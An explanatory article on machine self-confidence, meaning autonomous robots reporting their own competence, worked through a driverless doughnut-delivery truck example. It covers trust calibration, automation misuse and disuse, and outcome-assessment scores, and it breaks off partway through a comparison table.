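# Machine self-confidence: robots that report their own competence, and what the reports do to human trust

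## Why would a robot need to tell people how competent it is?

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous robot's own estimate of whether it can do a task well enough, given what it knows about the world, itself and its reasoning. Some robotics researchers propose that robots report this estimate to the people in charge of them, as a number, a word or a display. They hope people will then use a robot when it can do the job and not otherwise. The proposal draws on several decades of research into how people come to trust automatic systems, such as autopilots and factory controllers, and why they often trust them too much or too little.

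Engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder have worked on machine self-confidence since the mid-2010s. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a driverless truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network where a motorcycle gang roams. The gang will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Nobody knows where the gang is, though sensors along the roads give hints. A detour may let the truck locate the gang first but takes much longer, while the direct road is quicker and riskier. A human dispatcher oversees the delivery but has no detailed knowledge of the truck's software and no control over its driving. The dispatcher's only decision, made before the truck leaves, is whether to send it or cancel the delivery.

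The dispatcher is the truck's operator, the person who decides whether and how to use the robot, usually without expert knowledge of how it works inside. That decision depends partly on how well the truck can do this particular delivery, but the dispatcher has no good way of finding out.

### How the truck chooses its route

The truck's software treats the delivery as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices when chance affects the results. A state is everything the model keeps track of at one moment, here the positions of the truck and the gang. The truck's possible actions in each state are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay in place. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the chosen action, so they represent the uncertainty about which way the gang will ride. "Markov" refers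 to the assumption that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the truck and the gang got there.

Rewards are numbers that score what happens at each step. Israelsen and colleagues use −100 for every time step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck and +1,000 if the truck reaches its destination uncaught. They chose these values arbitrarily, for illustration. A truck that arrives after six steps scores 400, and one that arrives after 24 steps scores −1,400. A truck caught after three steps scores −1,300, if the run ends there. The software therefore ranks a very late delivery below an early robbery. Many dispatchers would disagree with that ranking, and they wouldn't learn from their job that the software uses it. Designers can change the numbers to make the truck more or less cautious.

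A policy is the rule by which the truck chooses an action in each state. The software looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average over all the ways chance could play out. The total for a single run is

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Engineers call the program that searches for the policy a solver. An exact solver has to work through every combination of state and action, often more than a robot has time for, so many robots use solvers that settle for an approximate answer.

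This simple version also assumes that the gang's location is always known, which would require accurate sensors on every road. With less complete or accurate sensors, the software has to plan using probabilities for the gang's location. The problem then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, which belongs to the same family but is harder to solve.

### What the dispatcher cannot see

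A dispatcher who has watched a human driver handle one bad night can guess fairly well how the same driver will handle the next. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted by Israelsen and colleagues, said in a 2023 interview that people make such judgements quickly, but that the judgements do not carry over to AI systems, which succeed and fail in ways that people do not.

If the truck can deliver doughnuts, it can almost certainly deliver bread or medical supplies over the same roads, since the cargo does not change the difficulty of the task. But an instruction to save fuel, avoid potholes or never exceed the speed limit may change the difficulty a lot if the designers did not allow for it, even though it would sound like a small request to a dispatcher used to human drivers. Unusual weather may disturb the sensors, and the onboard computer may lack the power to find a safe route in time. Designers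 have to make assumptions about all of this, and no one can guarantee that every assumption will hold on every trip. Even when one fails, the truck might still succeed by luck, for example if the gang's motorcycles break down.

The dispatcher would benefit from information about tonight's delivery on these roads. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017) gives examples from an earlier form of the problem, in which an unmanned ground vehicle tries to leave a road network without meeting a pursuer. The vehicle might report its plan's probability of success, or that the mission is not going as expected. The operator in that version could question the vehicle, pass on advice and switch its planning between "aggressive" and "conservative". The dispatcher has only two options, and so depends even more on what the truck reports at the start.

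### The trust cycle

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, place such messages in a "trust cycle". Trust, in their account, is a person's willingness to depend on the robot after considering its characteristics, such as its competence. Trust leads to reliance, which is what the person does: assign the robot a task, accept its plan, ask for a different plan, or switch off the autonomy and drive by remote control. The robot acts, and the operator sees the results along with any signals the designers built in. Israelsen and Ahmed use the word "assurance" for any property or behaviour of the robot that raises or lowers trust. Assurances therefore affect how the operator relies on the robot, and the operator uses what happens as evidence for the next decision.

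An assurance, such as a robot's report of its own competence, can influence people only through their trust. Israelsen stressed that no effect on trust can force a person to act in a given way. Some of a person's trust also comes from sources the robot can't change, such as a general disposition to trust machines or a belief that regulators oversee them adequately. A report of competence mainly affects beliefs about the robot that gives it.

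The cycle can go wrong without anyone making an obvious mistake. Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*, describes it as a closed loop. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they learn little about what it can do, and their trust has no chance to grow. People who trust a system highly may check on it less, so their trust can keep growing even while the system makes occasional errors. Two operators who start with slightly different opinions of the same machine can end up with one using it for everything and the other for nothing. The loop is especially awkward for the dispatcher, because a cancelled run gives no evidence about whether the truck would have got through.

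### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The usual names for what goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 article *Humans and automation*. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or bias their decisions. The dispatcher misuses the truck by trusting that it will arrive because it always has, and sending it out in a storm that has blinded half its sensors. Lee and See give two real cases. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

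Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley single out false alarms as a common cause, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose the gang is near the truck's road on one night in a hundred, and a warning system always detects it but also goes off on 5 percent of the safe nights. Over a hundred nights, the dispatcher will get about six warnings, of which about five will be false. Canceling the delivery at every warning is disuse of the truck, since the dispatcher loses about five safe deliveries for each robbery avoided. A dispatcher who learns to ignore the warnings is instead disusing the alarm, and will eventually send the truck out on a night when the gang is there.

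Abuse has two meanings in this literature, and they concern different people. Parasuraman and Riley use the word for what designers and managers do when they automate a function and put the automation into service without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever the automation doesn't do. A delivery company would commit abuse in this sense if it replaced its drivers with driverless trucks and gave the dispatcher two buttons but no information for choosing between them. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. The dispatcher in this example can only guess, and will sometimes rely on a truck that can't make the delivery and sometimes reject one that can.

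Israelsen and Ahmed restate abuse as the inappropriate application of a robot, where application means the choice to deploy it in a certain context. Under their definition, an example would be a company that sends trucks designed for roads with sensors into a district that has none. More people can commit abuse in this sense, since an operator may also choose where to deploy a robot. The definition also blurs the line with misuse, because someone who deploys a truck where it cannot cope is usually expecting too much of it. The change in definition matters for self-confidence reports because a report that reaches the dispatcher on the night of the delivery might influence a choice to deploy, but it comes too late to influence the design of the dispatcher's job.

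### Why certification is not enough

Engineers already use verification and validation to show that a system works. They assemble structured evidence that the system meets its specification, and an authority may certify it on that evidence. Israelsen and Ahmed call this a hard assurance. They contrast it with soft assurances, such as self-confidence reports, which designers intend to influence the operator's trust and, through trust, how much the operator relies on the system.

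Hard assurances seldom help an operator who faces a single task. They use terms meant for certifiers, which most operators could not easily apply. They also describe the system under conditions specified in advance, while the dispatcher has to deal with tonight's weather and sensors, and a gang whose habits may have changed. A certificate doesn't change with the truck's chances of getting through on a given night.

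The two kinds can overlap. Israelsen and Ahmed cite a system by Raman and colleagues that lets people without expert training describe a task in structured everyday language. If the task is feasible, the system builds a controller guaranteed to satisfy the instructions. If not, it explains which instructions conflict or cannot be met. The operator benefits from a formal proof without having to read it. But such methods need a precise specification, which is hard to write for a gang that moves unpredictably.

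Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish integral assurances, which are part of how a robot works, from supplemental ones, which designers could remove without changing the robot's performance. A vehicle that slows down when its software estimates a higher risk of collision gives an integral assurance, because slowing down is part of how it drives. A figure on the dispatcher's screen is supplemental if the truck would drive the same way without it. Supplemental assurances can encourage appropriate reliance, but they depend on how people respond. Israelsen and Ahmed warn designers not to expect the same effect from both kinds.

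### Reliance that fits, whatever people say about trust

These reports are meant to help people trust a robot as much as its competence warrants. Lee and See advise: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A report that leads the dispatcher to cancel a hopeless run is useful, even though it lowers the dispatcher's trust in the truck.

Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms of how well it follows a system's capability. Their first requirement is that the overall level of trust match the level of capability, so that people neither overtrust nor distrust the system. They call this calibration, a word that also has a separate, statistical meaning for forecasts. But matching the overall level is not enough. Suppose a truck completes 95 percent of its runs on clear nights and 35 percent on stormy ones. With three clear nights for every stormy one, it completes 80 percent overall.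 A dispatcher who expects 80 percent every night is right on average, but will keep sending the truck into storms. Lee and See would say that this trust has poor resolution, because it changes little when capability changes a lot, and low temporal specificity, because it follows the long-run record rather than changes from night to night. They also want trust to distinguish between parts of a system, so that a dispatcher might trust the truck's steering but doubt its sensors.

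There is some evidence that telling people about a machine's limits helps them plan around its weaknesses. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots who knew that an aid for predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between the aid and the raw data. Other work in their review found that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable results can hurt trust more than a large but constant one.

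*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted. This suggests that an honest account of how a machine fails can make people rely on it more than they should.

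Israelsen and Ahmed draw a different lesson from the same work. They report that feedback on the aid's performance tended to raise participants' stated trust without a matching change in their behaviour. They conclude that designers should aim to adjust what people do. Behaviour is concrete and measurable, whereas researchers can only assess trust indirectly, through questionnaires that people answer inconsistently.

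More recent evidence supports this. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 active-duty military aviators perform several simultaneous tasks in a simulation, using automation that was right either 70 or 90 percent of the time. Neither the aviators' general propensity to trust technology nor their stated trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. The kind of task and the workload mattered more. Aviators under heavier load were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. In earlier experiments covered by Lee and See's review, a model that tracked changes over time and included trust accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance. Trust probably does matter, but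 workload, the effort of engaging the automation and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they act on that trust. A questionnaire after the delivery could show that the dispatcher liked the truck's report, but to find out whether the report was useful, researchers would have to look at which runs the dispatcher sent and which they cancelled.

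## What does machine self-confidence mean, and how does it differ from measured reliability?

The term "machine self-confidence" dates from 2015, when Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes used it in a conference paper, *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*. They wanted to alert operators to gaps in a robot's perception and decision-making while it worked. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) summarises their idea of self-confidence as the robot's belief in its ability to meet its mission goals. Researchers have since changed how a robot forms that "belief", which affects what an operator can learn from a report.

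### From experts' ratings to calculated estimates

Hutchins and colleagues modelled a robot's work as a sequence of sensing, optimisation and verification, and action, and designed a display called a trust annunciator panel. As Israelsen and Ahmed describe it, the panel showed how uncertainty in the sensors would affect the quality of their output and, in turn, the mission. It had similar indicators for the planning algorithm. On a foggy night, the doughnut dispatcher might see that the roadside sensors were working badly, but that this mattered little for a delivery two streets away.

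Experts on the system, not the robot, set these values beforehand. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, point out that this approach needs an expert to assign a value for every situation the robot could meet. With five kinds of weather, four levels of sensor coverage and fifty road networks, the experts would already have a thousand combinations to rate. The values would also reflect the experts' confidence when they filled in the table and leave out anything the robot had learned since.

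In November 2015 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a three-day symposium on self-confidence in autonomous systems in Arlington, Virginia, according to its programme. The paper titles in *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* show how loosely people used the idea at the time. Topics included a robot picking parts out of a bin, adaptive flight control, software agents that gauge how well they have understood language, and, in a paper by Kennedy, Sibley and Coyne, self-confidence in a military environment. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) describe several of the early approaches as ad hoc methods for niche applications.

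### Why a chance of success is not enough

Sweet, Ahmed, Kuter and Miller had the robot do the calculation in their 2016 paper *Towards Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*. According to Israelsen and colleagues, they combined the probability that a task will succeed with the sensitivity of that probability to the uncertain data behind it. (Kuter and Miller had already proposed a related measure for planning software, based on how well a plan holds up against things that could go wrong.)

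Suppose the truck could make either of two deliveries tonight, and its software gives each a 90 percent chance of success. For the first, the chance is 90 percent whether or not a certain roadside sensor is working. For the second, it is 95 percent if the sensor works and 45 percent if it doesn't. The software puts the chance that the sensor works at 90 percent, so the overall figure is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

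If the dispatcher has to decide at once and can learn nothing more, the probability of success is all they need, and the two deliveries are equally good bets. But if the dispatcher can phone someone to check the sensor, the call could help only with the second delivery. The second estimate also depends on how often the sensor works. If it really works only half the time, the chance of success on the second delivery drops to 70 percent, while the first stays at 90.

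In their 2024 paper, Israelsen and colleagues add that a plan can have a high probability of success even if it will probably succeed only by a small margin. A truck that usually arrives one minute before its deadline and one that usually arrives an hour early might both have a 90 percent chance of arriving on time. Most engineers would have more confidence in the second, because a small error in the assumed driving speed could make the first late on most nights. Israelsen and colleagues compare this with other branches of engineering, where designers become more confident in a product as its safety margins grow and less confident as the uncertainties grow. They conclude that self-confidence is generally not the same as the likelihood of success.

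A report therefore needs its own scale. Matthew Aitken, then a master's student at the University of Colorado Boulder, proposed one in 2016 that runs from −1 (a complete lack of confidence in achieving the mission's objectives) through 0 (total uncertainty) to 1 (complete confidence). Israelsen and Ahmed explain that the single number should let even a novice judge quickly whether the robot can cope.

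Aitken's proposal does not specify how to convert scores to probabilities, so a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean a 75 percent chance, although the scale is easy to misread that way. The meaning of zero has also changed. In the 2024 work of Israelsen and colleagues, a zero on one component of self-confidence means that the likely gains and losses, measured against the minimum acceptable result, balance out. A dispatcher who sees a zero might wonder whether the truck has calculated that its prospects are evenly balanced or has no good basis for a calculation. The two cases call for different responses, because more information would probably help in the second.

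### The definition now in use

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed definition of machine self-confidence. It is an agent's "perceived ability to achieve assigned goals" within a defined region of autonomous behaviour, after the agent has accounted for uncertainty in its knowledge of the world, its own state, and its reasoning and execution.

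The "agent" is the robot's decision-making software, together with its models and data. In the 2024 version, Israelsen and colleagues treat the hardware as part of the context in which the agent operates. If a company installs the same software on a truck with a slower processor, the agent is the same, but its self-confidence may need to be lower because the agent may not have time to find a good route.

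"Perceived" means that the value is an estimate and can be wrong. The idea doesn't require a mind, although the word suggests one, as does "self-trust", which Israelsen and Ahmed use in their 2022 paper. They compare it to a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that estimates something like a vehicle's position by combining noisy measurements with a model of how the vehicle moves. With each estimate, the filter calculates how large its error is likely to be. Engineers can compare these calculated errors with the real ones in simulations and sensor data. If the two match, people have good reason to believe a large error estimate, without thinking that the filter feels unsure. Israelsen and Ahmed want to do the same for a robot's ability to complete a whole task, which is much harder because success depends on many more things than position does.

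The phrase "assigned goals" ties self-confidence to a particular task. Someone also has to supply a competency standard, which defines how well the task must be done. For the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues suggest standards such as an expected delivery time, an acceptable share of damaged doughnuts, or the number of police tickets and complaints. A dispatcher might care most about delivery time and a city official about complaints, so the same truck on the same night could have high self-confidence by the dispatcher's standard and low self-confidence by the official's.

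Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) also treat the standard as essential. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, they list three things a robot needs to assess itself: algorithms capable of doing the task, a standard for acceptable performance, and an estimate of its own performance to compare with the standard. Without the standard, the truck could estimate that it will arrive in 40 minutes but couldn't report whether that is good enough.

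The "region" is roughly the range of conditions in which the designers intend the robot to work by itself. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of such limits in their 2024 paper. The truck can avoid the gang over a range of 80 kilometres, carrying 200 kilograms of doughnuts at no more than 50 kilometres an hour, while the roadside sensors are between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius. In their 2018 paper, they use −1, the bottom of the scale, for a task that falls completely outside the robot's limits in some respect. The truck can report that a task is outside its limits only if it can detect this, so if the sensors don't transmit their temperature, it may drive into a heatwave with its self-confidence unchanged.

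The doughnut delivery involves all three uncertainties. Uncertainty about the world includes where the gang is and which way it will ride. Uncertainty about the truck's own state includes its exact position on the road. Uncertainty about reasoning and execution arises because the truck often uses an approximate solver, which may miss a better route, and because the truck may not manage a turn that the solver has chosen. These uncertainties must affect the truck's estimate as much as they affect the task, but the truck doesn't have to remove them. A possible ten-metre error in the truck's position could matter a lot at a junction and hardly at all on a long straight road.

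The definition covers more than existing software can calculate. The methods in the 2024 paper focus on decision-making, and Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that these methods largely assume the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. A high score from their software is therefore weaker evidence of competence than the definition might lead a dispatcher to expect, especially when the robot's cameras are dirty.

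### A classifier's score and an operator's confidence

Many robots already produce numbers that engineers call confidence. An image classifier, a program that labels what a camera picks up, usually attaches a score to each label. It might label a shape at the roadside as a motorcycle with a score of 0.97. That score applies only to one label for one image, and doesn't account for whether the truck can get past the motorcycle or how late the doughnuts can be. The truck could have very low self-confidence despite that score, because it has correctly recognised the gang on the only road to its destination.

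A classifier can also give a wrong label a high score, particularly for scenes unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Israelsen and Ahmed, wanted to prevent image classifiers from failing without warning in unfamiliar situations, so they used errors on training images to build a model that predicts errors on new ones. Some other methods produce better uncertainty estimates from the start. A Gaussian process, for example, is a statistical model whose predictions become less certain the further a new case lies from the training data.

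The boundary between a classifier's confidence and a robot's self-confidence isn't always sharp. Kahn and colleagues, also cited by Israelsen and Ahmed, trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a vehicle will collide, given its current state, observations and planned movements, and how uncertain that probability is. This is closer to self-confidence because it concerns the outcome of the vehicle's actions, although it covers only one hazard. Kaipa and colleagues used statistical tests to estimate how likely a bin-picking robot is to find the right part with its sensors. Finding the right part is a large share of that robot's job, so confidence in its perception is a reasonable but incomplete guide to whether it will succeed.

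Before researchers applied "self-confidence" to machines, they used it for operators' confidence in their own ability to do a job by hand. Lee and Moray (1994) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant who could switch between automatic and manual control. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual skill, and to take control themselves when they didn't. More recently, *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how drivers' moment-to-moment trust in an automated vehicle relates to their confidence in themselves.

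An operator who can take over the driving should compare the robot's reported chance of success with their own. If the robot reports 80 percent and the operator could manage 95 percent by remote control, the operator should probably drive. If the robot reports 60 percent and the operator would manage only 40, the robot should drive, even though 60 percent sounds poor. Operators can also misjudge their own skill, so an accurate report from the robot doesn't guarantee the right choice. The doughnut dispatcher can't drive the truck, so they only have to compare the robot's report with the cost of cancelling.

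### A fleet's average and a single delivery

A reliability measure is a figure that people obtain from outside the robot, such as its success rate in tests or the average time between failures. Suppose a company's trucks succeed in 90 percent of their runs. Eighty percent of the runs are on open road networks, where the trucks succeed 99 percent of the time. The other 20 percent are on networks with dead ends, where the gang can trap a truck, and there the trucks succeed only 54 percent of the time. The average is correct:

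0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%.

In a hundred runs the company loses about ten trucks, about nine of them on networks with dead ends. A dispatcher who knows only the average loss rate will overestimate the truck's chances on those networks.

How much harm this does depends on how bad it is to lose a truck. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 1, a cancelled run 0 and a lost truck −c. If p is the chance of success, sending the truck is worthwhile when p is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when c is less than p/(1 − p). That limit is 9 for the fleet average, 99 for open networks and about 1.2 for networks with dead ends.

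| Cost of a lost truck, in deliveries | Dispatcher who knows only the average | Dispatcher who knows the chance for each kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.2 | Sends every truck | Sends every truck |
| 1.2 to 9 | Sends every truck | Sends trucks on open networks only |
| 9 to 99 | Cancels every run | Sends trucks on open networks only |
| More than 99 | Cancels every run | Cancels every run |

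If a lost truck costs as much as two deliveries are worth, the dispatcher who relies on the average gains the value of 70 deliveries per hundred runs, and the better-informed dispatcher gains 77.6. The average leads to misuse, because the dispatcher sends trucks into networks where they lose more than they earn. If a lost truck costs 20 deliveries, the same average leads to disuse, because the dispatcher cancels runs on open networks that would almost certainly have succeeded. If trucks are very cheap or extremely expensive, more detailed information doesn't change the decision, so a company would have little reason to pay for self-confidence reports if this were the only decision they informed.

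A self-confidence report can be more accurate about tonight's delivery than the fleet average is. Before the truck leaves, its software can simulate the delivery many times on a map of the network. If the simulation represents the dead ends and the gang's behaviour accurately, the simulated delivery will succeed about 54 percent of the time. But if the map shows two of the dead ends as through roads, it may succeed 99 percent of the time, and the dispatcher would be worse off than with the fleet average.

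### Is self-confidence just reliability under particular conditions?

A sceptic could reply that the dispatcher only needs better records. If the company sorted its past runs by type of network, it would find the 54 percent without the truck assessing itself. On this view, self-confidence is reliability under given conditions, P(success | conditions), estimated by the robot.

The sceptic is right about the fleet example. With only two kinds of network and a long record, the dispatcher needs nothing more, and a table on the wall would be cheaper than new software. When the competency standard is yes or no, such as whether the truck arrives uncaught, researchers also check self-confidence much as the sceptic would expect, by comparing the stated chances of success with the actual success rate.

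But the number of matching past runs drops quickly as the conditions become more specific. Out of 1,000 past runs, 200 would be on networks with dead ends, enough to estimate the 54 percent success rate to within about 7 percentage points either way. If the company also sorted those 200 runs into ten combinations of weather and sensor coverage, each group would have about 20 runs and the margin would grow to about 22 points, so a true rate of 54 percent could easily look like 35 or 75. For a network that no truck has driven on, the company would have no record and would have to guess which old network the new one most resembles.

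The truck's software can simulate a new network thousands of times without losing any trucks. This removes most of the error that comes from having few runs, but leaves any error that comes from a wrong model, such as an inaccurate map.

The truck may also have information that the company's records lack. For example, its solver may have run out of time tonight before it settled on a good policy. A clerk who sorts runs only by weather and road type would count any resulting loss as bad luck. The sceptic could ask the company to record solver problems too, but the clerk would then need access to the truck's internal workings and would need to know in advance which of them mattered. The records would then rely on much the same evidence as the truck's self-assessment. The sceptic is largely right about what a self-confidence report estimates, at least when success is a simple yes or no, but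 underrates how hard it would be for anyone outside the robot to make the same estimate before every task.

Practical constraints can also limit outside access to the robot. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025) deals with supervisors of aircraft that fly out of sight. Without the aircraft's self-assessment, these supervisors would have to interpret complex sensor and telemetry data themselves. They need to know the conditions on each flight to keep a useful record of them.

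External measures have the important advantage of not depending on the robot's own assumptions. Suppose a bridge on the truck's usual route closes and nobody updates the truck's model. Every simulated delivery will still cross the bridge, so the truck's self-confidence will stay high however often the software repeats the calculation. But within a week, the company's records will show a run of late deliveries. Israelsen and colleagues accept this limit in their 2024 paper, writing that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

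To measure reliability, a company has to run the robot, and sometimes lose it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robotic truck fails on fewer than 1 percent of runs would take about 300 runs in a row without a failure, all under similar conditions. If the designers then update the planning software, the result applies only to the old version. A self-confidence estimate can take the new software into account immediately, although nobody will yet know how accurate it is.

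A company that has both figures can also learn from cases where they disagree. If the truck reports near-certain success on networks where a long record shows a 54 percent success rate, the dispatcher should go by the record, and the engineers should look for what the truck's model leaves out. If the truck reports a low chance of success on a network where deliveries have always gone well, the record is a weaker guide because it may not reflect a recent change, such as a sensor failure an hour ago. The dispatcher should find out what has changed before sending the truck.

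## How does a robot forecast whether a task will go well enough?

The software can simulate thousands of journeys before the doughnut truck leaves, but a dispatcher can't use them in that form. Outcome assessment reduces them to one number on Aitken's scale from −1 to 1 by comparing them with the worst result that a person would still accept. Aitken proposed this method too, and Israelsen and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 paper.

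Outcome assessment is one of five factors in the self-confidence framework. The other four are whether the robot has understood its instructions, whether its model of the world is accurate, how good its solver is, and what its past experience suggests. In their 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues explain that Aitken calculated the outcome score on the assumption that these four were perfect. A high score therefore means the task should go well if there are no problems with the other four factors.

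### From simulated journeys to a score

Each simulated journey starts from tonight's positions of the truck and the gang. The software looks up the policy's action for the current state, draws the next state from the transition probabilities, and repeats this until the truck arrives, the gang catches it or time runs out. It then records a result, z, where higher is better. In the simplest version, z is the journey's total reward, without the discount that the solver applies to later rewards.

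A person supplies the minimum acceptable result, z*, which is the competency standard for this calculation. The software then works out two averages over all the journeys:

UPM = average of max(z − z*, 0)

LPM = average of max(z* − z, 0)

UPM, the upper partial moment, is the average gain above the standard, with a gain of zero for any journey that falls short. LPM, the lower partial moment, is the average shortfall, with a shortfall of zero for any journey that meets the standard. The ratio UPM/LPM can be anything from zero to infinity, which is awkward to report, so Israelsen and colleagues convert it to a score on a fixed scale:

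I = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The score is 0 if the average gain equals the average shortfall, 1 if some journeys beat the standard and none falls short, and −1 if some fall short and none beats it.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a task with equal chances of ending at −5 or +25, with z* = 0. The average gain is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the average shortfall is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The ratio is 5 and the score is 10/15, or about 0.67. The robot has an even chance of meeting the standard, but the score is well above zero because the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

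The opposite can happen to the truck. Suppose that in 100 simulated deliveries, the truck arrives after six steps 70 times, for a total reward of 400 each time, and the gang catches it after three steps 30 times, for a total of −1,300 each time. With z* = 0, the average gain is 280 and the average shortfall is 390, so the score is about −0.16. The truck's self-confidence is slightly negative even though it gets through 70 percent of the time, because a robbery loses more than three times as much reward as a delivery earns.

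Some algebra makes the score easier to interpret. UPM − LPM equals the average result minus z*, and UPM + LPM equals the average distance between the results and z*. The formula is therefore the same as

I = (average of z − z*) / (average distance of z from z*).

The score is positive whenever the average result beats the standard. The spread of the results affects only how far the score is from zero. A robot that will certainly finish slightly above the standard scores 1, the same as one that will certainly finish far above it.

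### Setting the standard

A competency standard can come from an individual user, a company policy, a design specification or the law. For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues use a total reward of zero. Each step on the road subtracts 100 and an arrival adds 1,000, so a truck meets this standard if it arrives within ten steps without meeting the gang. They simulated one typical delivery 10,000 times, using an exact solver to find the best available policy. The results fell into two clusters, one for arrivals and one for robberies. The gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of the runs, and the score was negative. Better planning could not have raised the score, because the delivery itself was too hard for the standard.

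They also compared three road networks, simulating 1,000 deliveries on each with the same rewards, standard and type of solver. On the hardest network, the truck could not reach its destination without the gang catching it, so every simulated result fell below zero and the formula gave the lowest possible score. The next network had only a few paths to the destination, so the truck depended on the gang riding the wrong way. Its score was higher but still showed a serious lack of confidence. The easiest network had several escape routes and several paths to the destination, and its score was substantially higher. A dispatcher could use such scores to choose between deliveries without knowing how the truck plans.

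Because the score depends on the standard, a company could make its trucks look confident by setting a low one. To avoid misleading users, a display would need to show the score with its standard, for example "0.6 for arriving within ten steps".

The standard must also measure what the dispatcher cares about. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a truck loses reward for every step it spends on the road, even if it is skilfully avoiding the gang. The total reward therefore mostly reflects how quickly the truck can arrive, and is a poor measure of how well it can stay out of trouble. A dispatcher with patient customers might prefer a truck that survives longer, but that truck would get a lower score.

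### Why the robot doesn't just report its expected reward

Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to report the solver's expected reward, even though the solver already calculates it to choose a policy and reporting it would take less computation. The expected reward is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the results vary or how bad the worst ones are. Good and bad results can also cancel out, so an average of zero could come from a task that always breaks even or from one that ends in either a large gain or a large loss.

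The units of reward are also a problem, because designers choose reward values to make a robot behave well and can often change them without changing what the robot does. Suppose the truck's designers had set the penalty for a robbery at 200 instead of 1,000, and the truck still took the same routes. Each robbery in the 100 simulated deliveries above would score −500, and the expected reward would rise from −110 to 130, although the truck would be no better at its job.

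Outcome assessment still has this problem when z is a total reward. The same change would raise the truck's score from −0.16 to 0.30. A separate score helps because people can choose a different z for it, such as the delivery time, and use the rewards only in the solver.

People also judge risks differently from a program that maximises an average. According to cumulative prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and give too much weight to the chances of extreme results. Israelsen and colleagues considered basing the score directly on this theory, but that would require knowing how strongly each user feels about gains and losses. They instead chose partial moments, which financial analysts use to evaluate investments.

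Their standard formula includes the reference point, z*, but not the other two differences. It gives a shortfall of 5 the same weight as a gain of 5. For a dispatcher who feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the score for the task with equal chances of −5 and +25 should be about 0.43, rather than the formula's 0.67. Someone who reads 0.67 as a measure of how comfortable they should feel may accept more risk than they would like.

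Israelsen and colleagues also want the score to rank policies in the same order as the solver, with higher expected rewards getting higher scores. This doesn't always happen. A policy that is certain to earn 1 has a score of 1, while a policy with equal chances of −5 and +25 has an expected reward of 10 but a score of 0.67. Replacing the safe policy with the risky one would raise the robot's expected reward but lower its self-confidence. Many operators would welcome the warning, but they shouldn't assume that a falling score means worse planning.

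### Different forecasts with the same score

A more serious weakness is that very different risks can produce the same score. Suppose a robot has a 99 percent chance of finishing 1 above the standard and a 1 percent chance of finishing 33 below it. The average gain is 0.99 and the average shortfall is 0.33, so the ratio is 3 and the score is 0.5. A robot with a 75 percent chance of finishing 1 above the standard and a 25 percent chance of finishing 1 below it has the same ratio and score. An operator might reasonably accept frequent small failures and refuse a rare disaster, or the reverse, but can't tell from the score which risk the robot carries.

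Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. One remedy is to raise each gain or shortfall to a power α before averaging, which changes how much its size matters. With α = 0, size doesn't matter, and the ratio is the odds of beating the standard. With α = 1, the formula is unchanged. With α = 2, large gains and shortfalls count for much more than small ones. With z* = 0, the three forecasts discussed so far score as follows.

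| Forecast | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of +25, 50% chance of −5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 99% chance of +1, 1% chance of −33 | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.83 |
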